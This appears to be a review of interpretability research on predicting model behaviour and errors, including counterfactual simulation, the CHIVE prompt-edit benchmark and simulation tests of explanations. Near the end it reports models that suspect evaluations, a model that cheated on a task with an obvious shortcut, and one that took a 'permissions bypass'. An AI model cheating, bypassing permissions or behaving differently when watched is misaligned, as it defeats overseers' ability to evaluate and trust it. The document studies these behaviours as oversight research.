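The correct answer for every string in this test is "false", so a model could also improve its score by answering "false" more often. That is unlikely to be the main explanation, because accuracy on familiar strings, half of which are "true", fell by only 0.6 percentage points on average.

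A more important qualification is that the surprising result came from classifying heads by their behaviour on the new strings. An advance prediction can use only their behaviour on familiar strings, and a quarter of the heads that were sign-matching on familiar strings switched to favouring violations on the new ones. When the researchers classified heads on familiar strings, disabling either type tended to lower accuracy on new strings. The reversal is therefore good evidence that a pattern can accompany a rule while working against it, but it does not show that the heads used for advance prediction usually work against the rule.

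Li and colleagues suggest that the sign-matching result may occur because the heads are side effects of learning the nesting rule, or because they malfunction on new strings. Li and colleagues reject the idea that they are leftovers from early training, because weight decay made the heads more common.

The question task produced no reversal. When the researchers disabled the relevant heads in all 59 models that had them, average accuracy on new sentences changed by less than one percentage point, and every model remained perfect on familiar sentences. Other heads may have compensated, or the disabled heads may never have mattered. The team describes the reversal in the bracket task as "a proof of existence", not a general result.

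### Ablation on familiar data can mislead

In the same experiments, the ablation barely changed how the bracket models handled familiar strings but had large effects on new ones. Across models, the two effects had a correlation of only 0.24. These results cast doubt on a common way of checking explanations, in which researchers often disable a component, see little change on ordinary data and conclude that it is unimportant.

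That correlation is low partly because the scores on familiar strings changed so little, which left little variation to correlate with the effect on new ones. But the small change could easily have led an analyst to conclude that attention patterns did not matter. Li and colleagues suggest that the models contain backup mechanisms that work on familiar strings and become unreliable on new ones. An engineer could make the same mistake with the delivery robot. If it can steer by the kerb on its usual routes, switching off its response to yellow will change nothing there, even if that response determines where it goes after the repainting.

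A component's role can also change with the data. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* cites a feature that researchers had linked to a chatbot's refusals using chat-formatted text. The feature failed to generalise when they gave the same model ordinary web text.

### Prediction without a known cause

Li and colleagues compare their approach to genetics, where researchers can link red hair to painkiller tolerance across many people without first working out how the two are connected. Similarly, a hierarchical head may be a trace that the nesting rule leaves in a network. They argue that finding such a trace counts as understanding if it predicts what the model will do, even if the trace is not part of the mechanism. In *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025) studied more varied tasks and found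 that the most robust predictors were features with a distinctive causal role.

An attention pattern that is only a trace of a rule is less useful for some purposes than one that causes the model to follow it. For example, a developer who wanted a model to follow the nesting rule could not rely on adding sign-matching heads, since those heads seem to interfere with it. The link between pattern and rule may also be weaker in models trained differently, as the drop from 0.85 to 0.73 on unseen settings suggests.

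Finding a trace also takes many models. Researchers learned how reliable a sign hierarchical heads are by training 270 networks and testing them all on new strings, which was feasible because the largest had about 153,000 parameters. Now that they know these heads are a good sign, they can look for one in a single network. But a company with one large language model doesn't have many models to compare, and Li and colleagues expect individual heads to have less distinct roles at larger scale. Outside toy tasks, developers also rarely know the candidate rules.

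### From brackets to photographs

In *Diagnosing Generalization Failures from Representational Geometry Markers*, Chou, Kirsanov and colleagues (2026) looked for internal warning signs in more realistic models. They compare these signs to cholesterol, which doctors used to predict heart disease before they understood the biology. They trained image classifiers with different designs and settings on ten classes of pictures. Inside a network, the pictures of one class form a cloud of points. The researchers measured the cloud's effective dimension, roughly how many directions it spreads in, and its utility, which is low when the network has compressed the cloud more than it needs to.

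They then froze each network and trained a simple classifier on top of it to recognise new classes. Networks with lower dimension and utility on the familiar pictures did worse, even when their ordinary accuracy was similar. This suggests that these networks had kept too few of the features needed for new classes.

Chou and colleagues next applied the two measures to publicly available networks with an older and a newer version. The newer version always had higher accuracy on ImageNet, the large picture collection used to train both. The measures correctly predicted which version would do better on another data set in 92 of 126 comparisons (73%), while choosing the version with higher ImageNet accuracy was right only 37% of the time across all the networks. However, the measures favoured the older version for all but one of the designs in those comparisons. Always choosing the older version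 would have been right in 85 of the 126 comparisons, so the measures added much less than the comparison with ImageNet accuracy suggests.

The measures also did not work for every kind of shift. When the researchers kept the same classes but added noise or changed the brightness, ordinary test accuracy was the best predictor. So a developer would need to know what kind of shift to expect before choosing a predictor.

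Banerjee, Chaudhuri and colleagues (2026), in *Can Circuit Alignment Predict OOD Generalization?*, use circuits, the small sets of connected components that produce a particular output. Their method finds a circuit for each class in one type of picture and compares it with the circuits in another type. If S_ij is the similarity between the circuit for class i in the first type and class j in the second, then with c classes the score is

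CAS = (1/c) Σ_i S_ii − (1/(c(c − 1))) Σ_{i≠j} S_ij.

The first term is high if the network recognises a class in the same way in both types of picture. The second is high if the network uses similar circuits for different classes. With average similarities of 0.8 within classes and 0.3 between them, the score is 0.5.

The team ranked 48 classifiers by this score without using data from the type of picture they would be tested on. On PACS, a collection with four visual styles, the ranking correlated at 0.88 with the ranking by actual accuracy. A standard measure that compares internal activity instead of circuits reached 0.58. Peng, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Inside-Out*, also predict performance from circuits, but their method is for cases where unlabelled data from the new conditions are available.

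Banerjee and colleagues prove that their estimated ranking becomes more reliable as they sample more types of picture. Their proof that it matches the ranking by accuracy assumes that more accurate models always have higher scores, which they support with experiments but do not prove. Unlike the attention patterns in the bracket models, their circuits are meant to capture how a network reaches its answers, but the evidence that the score predicts accuracy is still a correlation across a population of models. The score compares models by overall robustness, so a developer could use it to choose among 48 classifiers but would still have to find out which pictures the chosen one gets wrong.

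## Causal mechanisms as predictors of language-model errors

Huang and colleagues predict errors one answer at a time instead of ranking whole models. They assume that a language model that reliably answers a type of question works through the same intermediate steps each time. If a step is missing when the model answers a new question, the answer is suspect. Most of their experiments use Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open chat model.

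### Finding a variable by swapping activations

In one of the five tasks, the model receives a text in which Anna and Ben are working at a school and Ben decides to give someone a book. It must output the name that appears only once, Anna. Earlier research suggested that models do this by tracking whether the correct name came first or second.

To find where the model stores this position, the researchers run it on two prompts:

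- **Base:** Anna and Ben are working, and Ben gives the book. The position is "first" and the answer is Anna.
- **Source:** Carl and Dana are working, and Carl gives the book. The position is "second" and the answer is Dana.

They then copy part of the model's internal activity from the source run into the base run and let the base run continue. If that part holds only the position, the answer should change from "Anna" to "Ben". An answer of "Dana" would mean they had also copied a name.

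A method called distributed alignment search learns which part to copy. If r_base and r_source are the activities at the same place in the two runs, the altered activity is

r_new = r_base + QᵀQ (r_source − r_base),

where the rows of Q are the learned directions and QᵀQ keeps only the part of the difference that lies along them. Training adjusts Q until the swaps produce the expected answers, using 10,000 pairs of prompts that the model had answered correctly. For the name task, the researchers used 256 directions in layers 9 to 12, at the point where the model reads the repeated name for the second time.

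Probes can't establish this kind of causal role. As *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) explains, a probe may read a property accurately from a layer even though later layers never use it.

### Two ways to predict an error

Suppose we replace the names with those of ancient Chinese poets, a change that lowered the model's accuracy on this task from 98% to 83%. In the prompt, Li Bai and Du Fu are working, and Du Fu gives the book to someone. The model answers "Li Bai".

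Counterfactual simulation checks whether the stored position does its job in other prompts:

1. Note the position implied by the model's answer, which is "first".
2. Copy the activity along the learned directions into a run on a familiar prompt, such as the one about Carl and Dana. The answer there should change from Dana to Carl.
3. Repeat this with other familiar prompts that the model answers correctly.
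4. Score the new answer by the share of runs that gave the expected result.

If nine runs out of ten do so, the score is 0.9. If only half do, the model may have reached "Li Bai" in some other way, and the answer is less trustworthy. Another version uses the probability of the expected words instead of counting successes.

The paper also allows the expected position to come from the new prompt instead of the model's answer. For this task, that effectively gives the method the correct answer, which would make errors much easier to spot.

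Value probing avoids the extra runs. The researchers train a simple classifier on familiar, correctly answered prompts to read "first" or "second" from the learned directions. The score for a new prompt is the probability the classifier assigns to the more likely value. For example, a reading of 55% "first" gives a score of 0.55, which suggests an error. The method fails when a model clearly stores the wrong position, because its wrong answer then gets a high score.

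### Results on familiar and changed prompts

Huang and colleagues compared these methods with two common alternatives, confidence scores and ordinary probes. Confidence scores use the probability that the model assigns to the words in its answer. An ordinary probe is a classifier trained on right and wrong answers. It uses the model's activity at the end of the prompt, whether or not that activity has a known causal role.

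Each method's score is its AUC-ROC, the probability that it ranks a random correct answer above a random wrong one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. The table shows one change for each task. It gives the best reported figure among the four versions of confidence scores, and likewise among the two versions of counterfactual simulation.

| Task | Prompts | Confidence | Ordinary probe | Value probing | Counterfactual simulation |
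|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Say whether a price is within a range | familiar | 0.804 | 0.955 | 0.888 | 0.907 |
| | different currency symbol | 0.631 | 0.627 | 0.777 | 0.856 |
| Name the person mentioned once | familiar | 0.935 | 0.822 | 0.804 | 0.999 |
| | Chinese names | 0.767 | 0.607 | 0.611 | 0.997 |
| Name a city's country | familiar | 0.836 | 0.895 | 0.603 | 0.924 |
| | examples all from Suriname | 0.739 | 0.858 | 0.652 | 0.931 |
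| Answer multiple-choice exam questions | familiar | 0.810 | 0.804 | 0.798 | 0.785 |
| | extra option claiming that A is correct | 0.770 | 0.694 | 0.774 | 0.810 |
| Pretend not to know Harry Potter | familiar | 0.682 | 0.940 | 0.774 | 0.919 |
| | reworded request | 0.739 | 0.648 | 0.649 | 0.772 |

On familiar prompts, there was little reason to prefer the causal methods, since the ordinary probe did best on two tasks and confidence did best on a third. But the probe lost much of its accuracy on most of the changed prompts. Counterfactual simulation did best on eight of the ten changes tested, though its lead on the reworded Harry Potter request was smaller than the variation between repeated experiments. Value probing was much less consistent.

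The city task shows the difference most clearly. Each prompt gave two example cities with their country, then asked about a city somewhere else. The model was right 89% of the time when the examples came from Vietnam and 72% when they came from Suriname. Over the same range, the best confidence score fell from 0.93 to 0.74, while the better version of counterfactual simulation stayed between 0.92 and 0.95.

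These comparisons change both the method and the location in the model where it is applied. To separate the two, the researchers also trained an ordinary probe on the causal variables. The results are good evidence that location matters. In the three tasks where these variables were not at the end of the prompt, moving the probe to them improved its score on all six changes. With Chinese names, for example, the score rose from 0.607 to 0.806.

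Huang and colleagues conclude that only features the model uses can reliably signal its behaviour. That is too strong as a general rule, because Kaufmann and colleagues had already predicted behaviour on new bracket strings by observation alone. It also conflicts with one result from the name task, where a probe on background features scored 0.749 and the probe on the causal variable scored 0.665 after the researchers reworded the whole prompt.

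### When the prediction arrives

Both methods need the model's activity on the new prompt. They can therefore flag a likely error before anyone checks the answer, but a developer can't use them to predict that Chinese names will cause errors before running the model on them. The explanation still comes before the shift, since the researchers locate the variable using only familiar prompts. For the delivery robot, the equivalent would be a monitor that checks on each trip whether the robot has identified its target door.

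Such a monitor would be most useful where answers are hard to check. But counterfactual simulation did best on tasks whose mechanism researchers already understood, such as deciding whether a price is within a range or which name appears once, and a short program can check those answers. For the exam questions, the researchers knew only how the model selects an option, not how it works out abstract algebra or international law. On those questions, the method did worse than confidence on familiar prompts and scored 0.04 higher than confidence when the misleading option was present.

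The test sets also contained equal numbers of right and wrong answers, whereas errors are usually rarer in practice. With the new currency symbol, for example, the model was still right 91% of the time. If a monitor caught 80% of errors and wrongly flagged 20% of correct answers, then in 1,000 of these answers it would flag 72 of the 90 errors and 182 correct answers, so only 28% of its warnings would be right.

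### The same methods on computer code

Judging code correctness is a more practical test, because checking code can take a lot of work. In *Which Signals of Code Correctness Survive Distribution Shift?*, Campos, Klassert and Ulges (2026) had two language models write programs and then judge, with a single "yes" or "no", whether each program was correct. The models were mediocre judges, with balanced accuracies between 57% and 74%, where guessing would give 50%. The researchers swapped activations to locate the internal variable that controls the verdict, then tried to predict which verdicts were right.

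The predictors were trained on programs in one language (Python, C++ or Java) and tested on programs in the same language or another. The table gives the average AUC-ROC.

| Model | Predictor | Same language | Different language |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Coder-30B | Confidence | 0.644 | 0.643 |
| | Ordinary probe | 0.761 | 0.668 |
| | Value probing | 0.758 | 0.728 |
| | Counterfactual simulation | 0.759 | 0.728 |
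| gpt-oss-20b | Confidence | 0.542 | 0.536 |
| | Ordinary probe | 0.774 | 0.668 |
| | Value probing | 0.713 | 0.646 |
| | Counterfactual simulation | 0.808 | 0.691 |

For Qwen3-Coder, the pattern matches the earlier study on a smaller scale. Value probing beat the best non-causal method by a statistically significant 0.04 on average. It used only six directions, but random sets of six did much worse, so the small number of directions does not explain the gain. For gpt-oss, neither causal method was significantly ahead.

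The predictors did worse when the kind of programming problem changed. When the researchers trained them on Qwen3-Coder's solutions to algorithmic puzzles and tested them on practical tasks that use software libraries, every trained predictor scored between 0.45 and 0.49, slightly worse than guessing, while confidence scored 0.55.

The swapping experiments were also a poor guide to which variables would predict errors. In some layers of gpt-oss, more than 90% of swaps changed the verdict as intended, yet value probing in those layers scored only 0.52 to 0.58 on programs in a different language. A variable can control the verdict without indicating whether it is right. Huang and colleagues had also found that some variables in the early layers of their model had strong causal effects but predicted errors poorly. They suggest that the model computes these variables easily whether or not its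 final answer is correct.

Much of the predictors' performance came from detecting how hard a problem was. When Campos and colleagues compared only verdicts on programs written for the same problem, every trained predictor for Qwen3-Coder scored about 0.62 after a change of language. The predictors could help decide which problems need more testing, but they were much less useful for identifying which of several verdicts on the same problem was wrong.

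### Misleading a model that counts characters

Researchers who understand a mechanism can also design an input that should make it fail. Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues did this in *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (2026), after working out how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku decides where to break a line of text.

Many documents wrap their lines at a fixed width, so a model continuing such a document has to judge whether the next word fits. This is hard because the model receives its tokens as numbers and can't see how long the words are. In the researchers' main example, the lines are 50 characters wide and the current one has reached 42. The next word, "aluminum", needs ten more characters with its space and full stop, so the model should start a new line.

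The researchers found that the model decides whether to break a line in three stages. Some attention heads count the characters since the last line break. Others compare this count with the width of earlier lines to estimate the space left, and later layers compare that space with the length of the planned word. To test whether the count mattered, the researchers replaced the model's internal representation of it with the average representation for other counts. This changed whether the model broke the line.

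They then examined the counting heads in other kinds of text. These heads normally attend to the previous line break, but in code diffs they sometimes attended to `@@`, which marks a place where it can make sense to restart the count. If the heads responded the same way in ordinary prose, inserting `@@` should disrupt the count.

In the aluminum example, the model gave a line break a probability of 0.79 before `@@` was inserted. The heads attended to the symbol as expected, and inserting it did substantially disrupt the prediction, even though the researchers kept the line the same length. The symbol also misled the model when they asked it directly to compare the lengths of two pieces of text. The model seemed to judge one of them only by the part after `@@`, as it would if its count had restarted there.

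To test whether any inserted characters would have the same effect, the team inserted 180 different pairs at the same places. Most had a moderate effect and usually left the line break as the most likely continuation. A few were strongly disruptive, mostly symbols used in code, such as `>>` and `}}`. Pairs that received more attention from the counting heads were generally more disruptive.

This advance prediction was much more specific than an error score because it specified the symbol, the heads that would respond to it and the decision that would go wrong. But the trial of 180 pairs would have exposed the weakness without knowledge of the heads, and it found other disruptive symbols that the researchers had not predicted. The analysis gave a reason to try `@@` and explained why it worked. The team did not measure how often such symbols cause mistakes in ordinary documents, and most of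 the evidence on line breaks comes from a single prompt.

The explanation also took a lot of skilled work. Gurnee and colleagues made little progress with probes at first, partly because they did not know which quantities to look for. Automatically discovered features gave them a starting point, but they understood the features only after testing them on specially wrapped text. T-Tech's *chasing the counting manifold in open llms* finds similar position features in open models and reports that automatically generated labels often missed the features' role in counting.

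## Predicting how a changed prompt changes a language model's behaviour

Gurnee and colleagues studied one mechanism at length before predicting that `@@` would disrupt it. To find out how often explanations help with predictions like this, researchers need a large collection of prompt changes whose effects they have measured.

Mills, Su and colleagues (2023), in *ALMANACS*, built an early benchmark of this kind. Its yes-or-no questions cover 12 topics, including moral dilemmas and hiring decisions. Each question fills five gaps in a template, and the test questions use some phrases that never appear in the training questions. The predictor is another language model, GPT-4. It reads ten similar training questions with the target model's answers and, in some conditions, an explanation of each answer. It then estimates the probability that the target will answer "yes" to a test question. If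 the true probability is y and the estimate is ỹ, the error is

y log(y / ỹ) + (1 − y) log((1 − y) / (1 − ỹ)).

With natural logarithms, an estimate of 0.6 for a true probability of 0.8 gives an error of about 0.09.

Without explanations, GPT-4's predictions had an average error of 0.10 for one small target model and 0.08 for another. With each of four kinds of explanation, including the target's own stated reasons and Integrated Gradients, the error was 0.09 to 0.10 for the first model and 0.08 to 0.10 for the second. No method consistently helped. GPT-4's predictions improved when the researchers gave it correct explanations, so the problem was probably the explanations, not GPT-4's ability to use them.

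### Finding odd behaviour in ordinary prompts

The ALMANACS questions are artificial, and its target models are now old. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, ran a more realistic test with newer tools. They built a system called CHIVE (short for "counterfactual hypothesis investigation via edits"), which searches for unexpected behaviour in a model's answers to ordinary prompts, most of them from real conversations with chatbots. It has four steps:

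1. **Sample.** The target model answers each prompt 30 times.
2. **Screen.** A second model, Claude Opus 4.6, reads the answers and looks for something unexpected that happens at least 30% of the time. It writes a yes-or-no question that defines the behaviour, and this question stays the same from then on.
3. **Investigate.** An agent running on the same model makes 5 to 15 edits to the prompt to find the cause. After each edit, the target answers another 30 times, and a third model counts how many answers show the behaviour.
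4. **Verify.** A judge scores how well the experiments support the agent's explanation, and the researchers keep investigations that score at least 8 out of 10.

An investigation costs about two dollars. In one, a model had turned a light-hearted comedy into a story of psychological decline. The agent traced this to the phrase "I'm hooked on being accepted" in the prompt. When the agent changed the wording to "I love being accepted", the story stayed a comedy.

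### The random-number function

In another investigation, a user had asked Google's Gemma-3-27B to explain an animation script that contained this function:

`function randomNum(max, min) { return Math.floor(Math.random() * max) + min; }`

`Math.random()` gives a number from 0 up to, but not including, 1. `randomNum(10, 2)` multiplies this number by 10, rounds down to get a whole number from 0 to 9, and adds 2. The result is between 2 and 11, but Gemma gave the range as 2 to 9. It made this kind of mistake in 26 of 30 answers, often after working through each step correctly.

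The agent renamed the parameters and tried other changes.

| Version of the prompt | Answers with the mistake |
|---|---|
| Original (`max`, `min`) | 87% |
| Parameters named `upper`, `lower` | 57% |
| Parameters named `range`, `offset` | 20% |
| Parameters named `a`, `min` | 17% |
| Parameters named `multiplier`, `offset` | 10% |
| Parameters named `max`, `offset` | 7% |
| Parameters named `a`, `b` | 3% |
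| Function shown without the rest of the script | 93% |
| Comment added to explain what the parameters do | 73% |
| Request to look for bugs | 43% |

The agent concluded that the two names together mislead Gemma by suggesting that the function returns a number between a minimum and a maximum. The experiments support this well, since either name alone caused few mistakes and the rest of the script made almost no difference.

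The agent also rejected the idea that Gemma was avoiding mentioning a bug to seem helpful, because 43% of answers were still wrong when Gemma was asked to look for bugs. The agent rejected this idea too hastily, since the request halved the mistakes. Karvonen and colleagues expect many of the agent's explanations to be partly wrong or incomplete, so they score predictions only against the measured effects of the edits.

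### Testing the tools

The researchers turned the experiments into claims of the form "this edit changes how often the behaviour occurs by at least 30 percentage points". They counted a claim as true if the measured change was at least 50 points and false if it was at most 15, and left out anything in between. The claim about `a` and `b` is therefore true, and a claim about the explanatory comment would be false. A claim about the request to look for bugs would be left out, because that edit changed the rate by 44 points. False claims still sound reasonable, because the agent chose each of those edits as worth trying.

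They also removed claims with a vague mechanism, an effect they couldn't reproduce, or an edit that changed several things at once. That left 1,294 claims about Gemma. For each claim, a predictor model received the conversation, the behaviour, its original frequency and a description of the edit. It then estimated the probability that the claim was true.

In some conditions, the predictor could also make up to five requests to a tool that reads the target's activations, the numbers inside the network as it processes the text:

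- An **activation oracle** is a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations. The predictor chooses a passage and asks a question about it.
- A **natural-language autoencoder** describes an activation in words. The predictor chooses up to 32 tokens per request and gets a description for each.
- A **sparse autoencoder** lists the 15 most active features at each of up to 32 chosen tokens, with automatically written labels.

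The predictor couldn't edit the prompt or change the activations, because doing either would come close to running the experiment whose result it had to predict. This ruled out methods like counterfactual simulation, which copies activations from one run into another and worked best for Huang and colleagues.

The table gives the AUC-ROC for ranking true claims above false ones.

| Predictor | Conversation only | With activation oracle | With natural-language autoencoder | With sparse autoencoder |
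|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.814 | 0.810 | 0.808 | 0.812 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.819 | 0.810 | 0.812 | 0.809 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.793 | 0.784 | 0.654 | 0.746 |

No tool gave any predictor an uplift, and two of them made Gemini's predictions much worse. The result was the same for a second target model, Qwen3-8B, whether or not it wrote out its reasoning before answering. Allowing two or ten requests instead of five, or more or fewer tokens per request, changed Opus's score by −0.012 to +0.004, with no statistically clear effect. Karvonen and colleagues also found no uplift when they rewrote the instructions by hand, let another model spend a night improving them, or tested all 4,433 claims without the quality filters.

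The baseline's score left room for improvement. Nobody knows how much, though, because some effects may be impossible to predict without making the edit.

### Why the tools did not help

The tools usually detected both the feature that the edit would change and the behaviour it might affect, but rarely connected the two. The researchers found an explicit statement that the feature caused the behaviour in the natural-language autoencoder's descriptions for only three of 479 true claims (0.6%). Reading the descriptions for every token, instead of just those the predictor had chosen, raised the share only to 1.2%.

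Weaker hints were more common. At least one description supported the proposed link for 47% of true claims and 30% of false ones. But the conversation already contained most of this information. Adding the hints to a prediction based on the conversation raised its AUC-ROC by only 0.001.

The outputs did change the predictor's answers, mostly towards saying that an edit would have no effect. With the natural-language autoencoder, Opus's accuracy rose from 74% to 81% on false claims but fell from 73% to 63% on true ones. Opus seems to have treated the lack of any sign of a cause in the outputs as evidence that there was no cause.

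In one case, Gemma had to look up the goals of a streamer on the video site Twitch, but the user hadn't named a channel. Gemma entered "xqc", which appeared in the prompt only as the default setting of an unrelated tool. "xqc" is also the name of a famous streamer, and the autoencoder's descriptions of the word were about famous streamers. The predictor therefore lowered its estimate that changing the default would matter from 0.56 to 0.32, but Gemma stopped entering "xqc" when the default was changed.

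The same tool helped when a user asked about the expression `*&a5` in code recovered from a compiled program. Gemma wrongly called it a trick to stop the compiler optimising the code. The predictor had to estimate the probability that Gemma would give the same wrong answer if it saw the expression alone. The descriptions all mentioned preventing optimisation and none mentioned recovered code, which suggested a memorised association. The predictor raised its estimate from 0.25 to 0.72, and Gemma did repeat the answer.

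These tools had done better in earlier tests, where researchers fine-tuned a model to hide something and an investigator tried to discover it. If a model is hiding a secret word, for example, an investigator can look in its activations for a concept that appears nowhere in the conversation. This doesn't help with the behaviours in CHIVE, because their causes are ordinary parts of the prompt. Karvonen and colleagues also consider that activations may not contain enough information about causes, or that the information may be there but current tools fail to extract it.

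The test also gives a tool no credit for suggesting an edit, because every claim comes with one. A tool could still be valuable if it suggested causes that nobody would otherwise consider. Karvonen and colleagues looked at four odd behaviours that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues (2026) had explained with natural-language autoencoders. In one, a model ignored a calculator's wrong answer because it had already worked out the right one. Karvonen and colleagues described each behaviour, without its cause, to two older Claude models. For every behaviour, both models included the cause among their first three guesses in at least six of ten attempts. This is a weak test of how surprising the causes were, since people who knew them wrote the descriptions, but it suggests that the tools' advantage in suggesting causes may be small too.

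### Training a model to predict its own behaviour

The same experiments can serve as training data. Karvonen and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on about 37,000 claims about its own behaviour, and the much larger Qwen3.5-397B on about 40,000. After each conversation, the model had to predict whether a particular edit would have changed what it did.

The researchers tested whether this skill carried over to a new kind of task by planting hints in prompts. In some prompts, the user gave an opinion about who was at fault in a personal dispute. In others, an exam question came with a cue such as "A Stanford professor thinks the answer is (B)". The model had followed the hint in every test case, but in half of them it would have given the same answer without it. The table shows how often each model predicted that removing the hint would change the answer. Opus 4.8 made its predictions from the conversation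 alone.

| Target and predictor | User's opinion: it mattered | User's opinion: it made little difference | Exam cue: it mattered | Exam cue: it made little difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, before training | 100% | 100% | 99% | 99% |
| Qwen3-8B, after training | 82% | 9% | 83% | 53% |
| Opus 4.8 on Qwen3-8B | 67% | 12% | 75% | 10% |
| Qwen3.5-397B, before training | 0% | 0% | 19% | 1% |
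| Qwen3.5-397B, after training | 11% | 0% | 45% | 1% |
| Opus 4.8 on Qwen3.5-397B | 32% | 3% | 62% | 3% |

Before training, the small model answered yes in nearly every case and the large one answered no in nearly every case. Training helped both, although the training data contained no planted hints. But the small model still gave many false alarms on exam questions, and the large one missed most cases where the user's opinion had mattered.

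On new claims from CHIVE, both trained models came within 0.03 of Opus's AUC-ROC. This held even for conversations from an automated tool that puts models in ethically difficult situations, which the training data had not included.

A model might learn to make these predictions from information about its internal state that outsiders lack. To test this, Karvonen and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B on the same claims about Qwen3-8B, and Qwen3-8B on claims about Llama. Each model predicted the other's behaviour as well as that model predicted its own. The training therefore seems to teach a model's habits, which another model can learn equally well. Belinda Li and colleagues (2026) had found an advantage for self-prediction when they tested the same two models on planted hints, and Karvonen and colleagues aren't sure why their result differs.

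A yes-or-no prediction is of limited use when a developer can make the edit and see what happens. An explanation in the model's own words could reveal a cause the developer hadn't considered, so the researchers also trained the models to write explanations. These helped weak predictors but made strong ones less accurate, because the explanations were specific and confidently worded but often wrong.

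Other researchers have started to reuse the method. *Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* (2026) describes running CHIVE on a newer model, Qwen3.6-27B, to produce training data.

### When nobody can run the experiment

A forum version of the study, *Evaluating Explanations of LLM Behavior In The Wild with Counterfactual Experiments*, drew a reply from one of the study's co-authors, apparently Samuel Marks. Marks calls the test fair and says the result lowered his opinion of the tools, but he questions how far the result extends. Every behaviour in the test depends on something an investigator can edit in the prompt, which favours methods that use only inputs and outputs. Marks expects internal tools to be most useful where such experiments are very hard.

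His main example is a model that avoids doing serious harm because it has detected that it is being tested, but doesn't mention this in its output. Ideally, researchers would make the test more or less realistic and see whether the model's behaviour changed, but it is hard to build a convincing situation in which a model could kill someone. Another example is an answer with a flaw that the model has detected but that is too subtle for people to spot.

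Marks still thinks the tools could have helped in CHIVE. In one case, Qwen3-8B had to choose two shows from a list of 14 and write a story about them. It chose *Phineas and Ferb* all 30 times and mentioned the show's popularity in its written reasoning. When the agent moved the show from the top of the list to the bottom, the model chose it only four times. A tool might have revealed that list position mattered, which is easy to overlook in the conversation. Misleading outputs offset any such successes in the test.

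The first example matters in practice because current models suspect tests. Apollo Research (2026), an organisation that tests AI models, names four models, from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta, that speculated during evaluations about whether they were being tested. It expects more capable models to be better at concealing such suspicions. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), which examines models before their release, reports in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that several properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening. Asking a model directly whether it suspects a test may also make it suspect one. *Probing Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025) reports that simple probes can instead detect test awareness from a model's activations.

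Detecting a model's suspicion that it is being tested does not establish that the suspicion changed its behaviour, and the tools in CHIVE failed at this second step. Anthropic used internal tools to examine transcripts from safety audits of its model Claude Mythos 5.2. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that the tools' outputs linked test awareness to a concrete choice by the model in 43% of transcripts. It criticises Anthropic for giving little or no estimate of how much the awareness altered the model's behaviour.

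In a blog post about CHIVE, Karvonen and colleagues discuss similar statements in Anthropic's system cards, the safety reports it publishes with new models. One states that a model "viewed its permissions bypass as a legitimate strategy". This explanation is reassuring only if the model would have obeyed the restriction when it considered a bypass illegitimate, which is a prediction about a different situation. They recommend treating such causal claims as suggestive until an experiment confirms them. They also note that most case studies in system cards don't report what a reader could have concluded from the transcript alone.

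Some experiments on test awareness are possible. peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, gave Claude Fable 5.2 a task that offered an obvious way to cheat, and it cheated 34% of the time. It cheated only 7% of the time when the prompt began with a sentence saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The same sentence had little effect on the previous version, Fable 5.1, which cheated 57% of the time without it and 53% with it. These are quick, tentative results from one task. The added sentence also made the test more obvious, which is much easier than removing all suspicion. If Fable 5.2 already suspected a test without that sentence, it might cheat more than 34% of the time in real use.

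Developers can also compare tests with real use. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) makes this comparison for six models that had to respond to warnings, restrictions and obstacles during long tasks. All six behaved less safely in the tests than in comparable real situations, whereas models that behave well only when watched would be expected to do the opposite. Telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference. Telling it what the test was measuring substantially raised its success rate if the description was correct and lowered it if the description was wrong. An internal tool that detected only "this is a test" would therefore have missed the model's belief about the test's purpose, which was the belief that affected its success rate. Hsu and Arnesen could measure the gap because the models had faced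 similar decisions in real use, but the severe harms in Marks's example have few or no real cases to compare with.

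## The proposal to score explanations by the predictions they improve

CHIVE judges a tool by whether it improves someone's predictions about a model. Researchers proposed this standard before today's language models existed. In *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017) complained that most evaluations of explanations came down to "you'll know it when you see it". Two of the experiments they suggested test how well people can simulate a model. In forward simulation, a person sees an input and an explanation and predicts the model's output, whether or not that output is correct. In counterfactual simulation, the person also sees the output and says what would have to change in the input to produce a different one.

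They argued for explanations because nobody can list every scenario in which a complex system might fail. They hoped explanations would reveal what the tests had left out.

### Early tests with people and their substitutes

Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, noticed that earlier simulation tests could make explanations look more useful than they were. In some tests, people predicted the model's output for the same input that the explanation described, and an explanation can reveal that output. Hase and Bansal therefore gave people explanations for one set of inputs and tested them on another. They also measured how well people did after seeing the same examples without explanations. They balanced the model's right and wrong answers, so that nobody could succeed by working out the right answer, and required a prediction for every input. In their version of counterfactual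 simulation, people predicted the model's output for an edited input.

Thirty-two students predicted the outputs of two kinds of model, one that judged movie reviews and one that guessed whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year. The study tested five explanation methods in 20 comparisons, and only two showed a statistically significant gain in the students' accuracy. LIME, which fits a simple weighted formula to a model's behaviour near one input, raised accuracy on the income task by 11 percentage points, from an average of 71%. A method that compares each input with a similar known case raised accuracy on edited inputs by 10 points, from an average of 63%. With 20 comparisons, about one would have been significant by chance even if no method worked. The students' ratings of the explanations did not predict how much the explanations helped them with edited inputs.

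Tests with people are slow, so researchers have looked for substitutes. *Use-Case-Grounded Simulations for Explanation Evaluation* (2022) replaces the person with a trained program. After 16 training examples, the program was right 94.2% of the time with LIME and 82.3% without explanations, compared with 81.9% and 70.7% for people. The same methods worked best for the program and for people, but the program was much more accurate. The program also received an explanation of the input it had to make a prediction about, so LIME may have revealed some answers.

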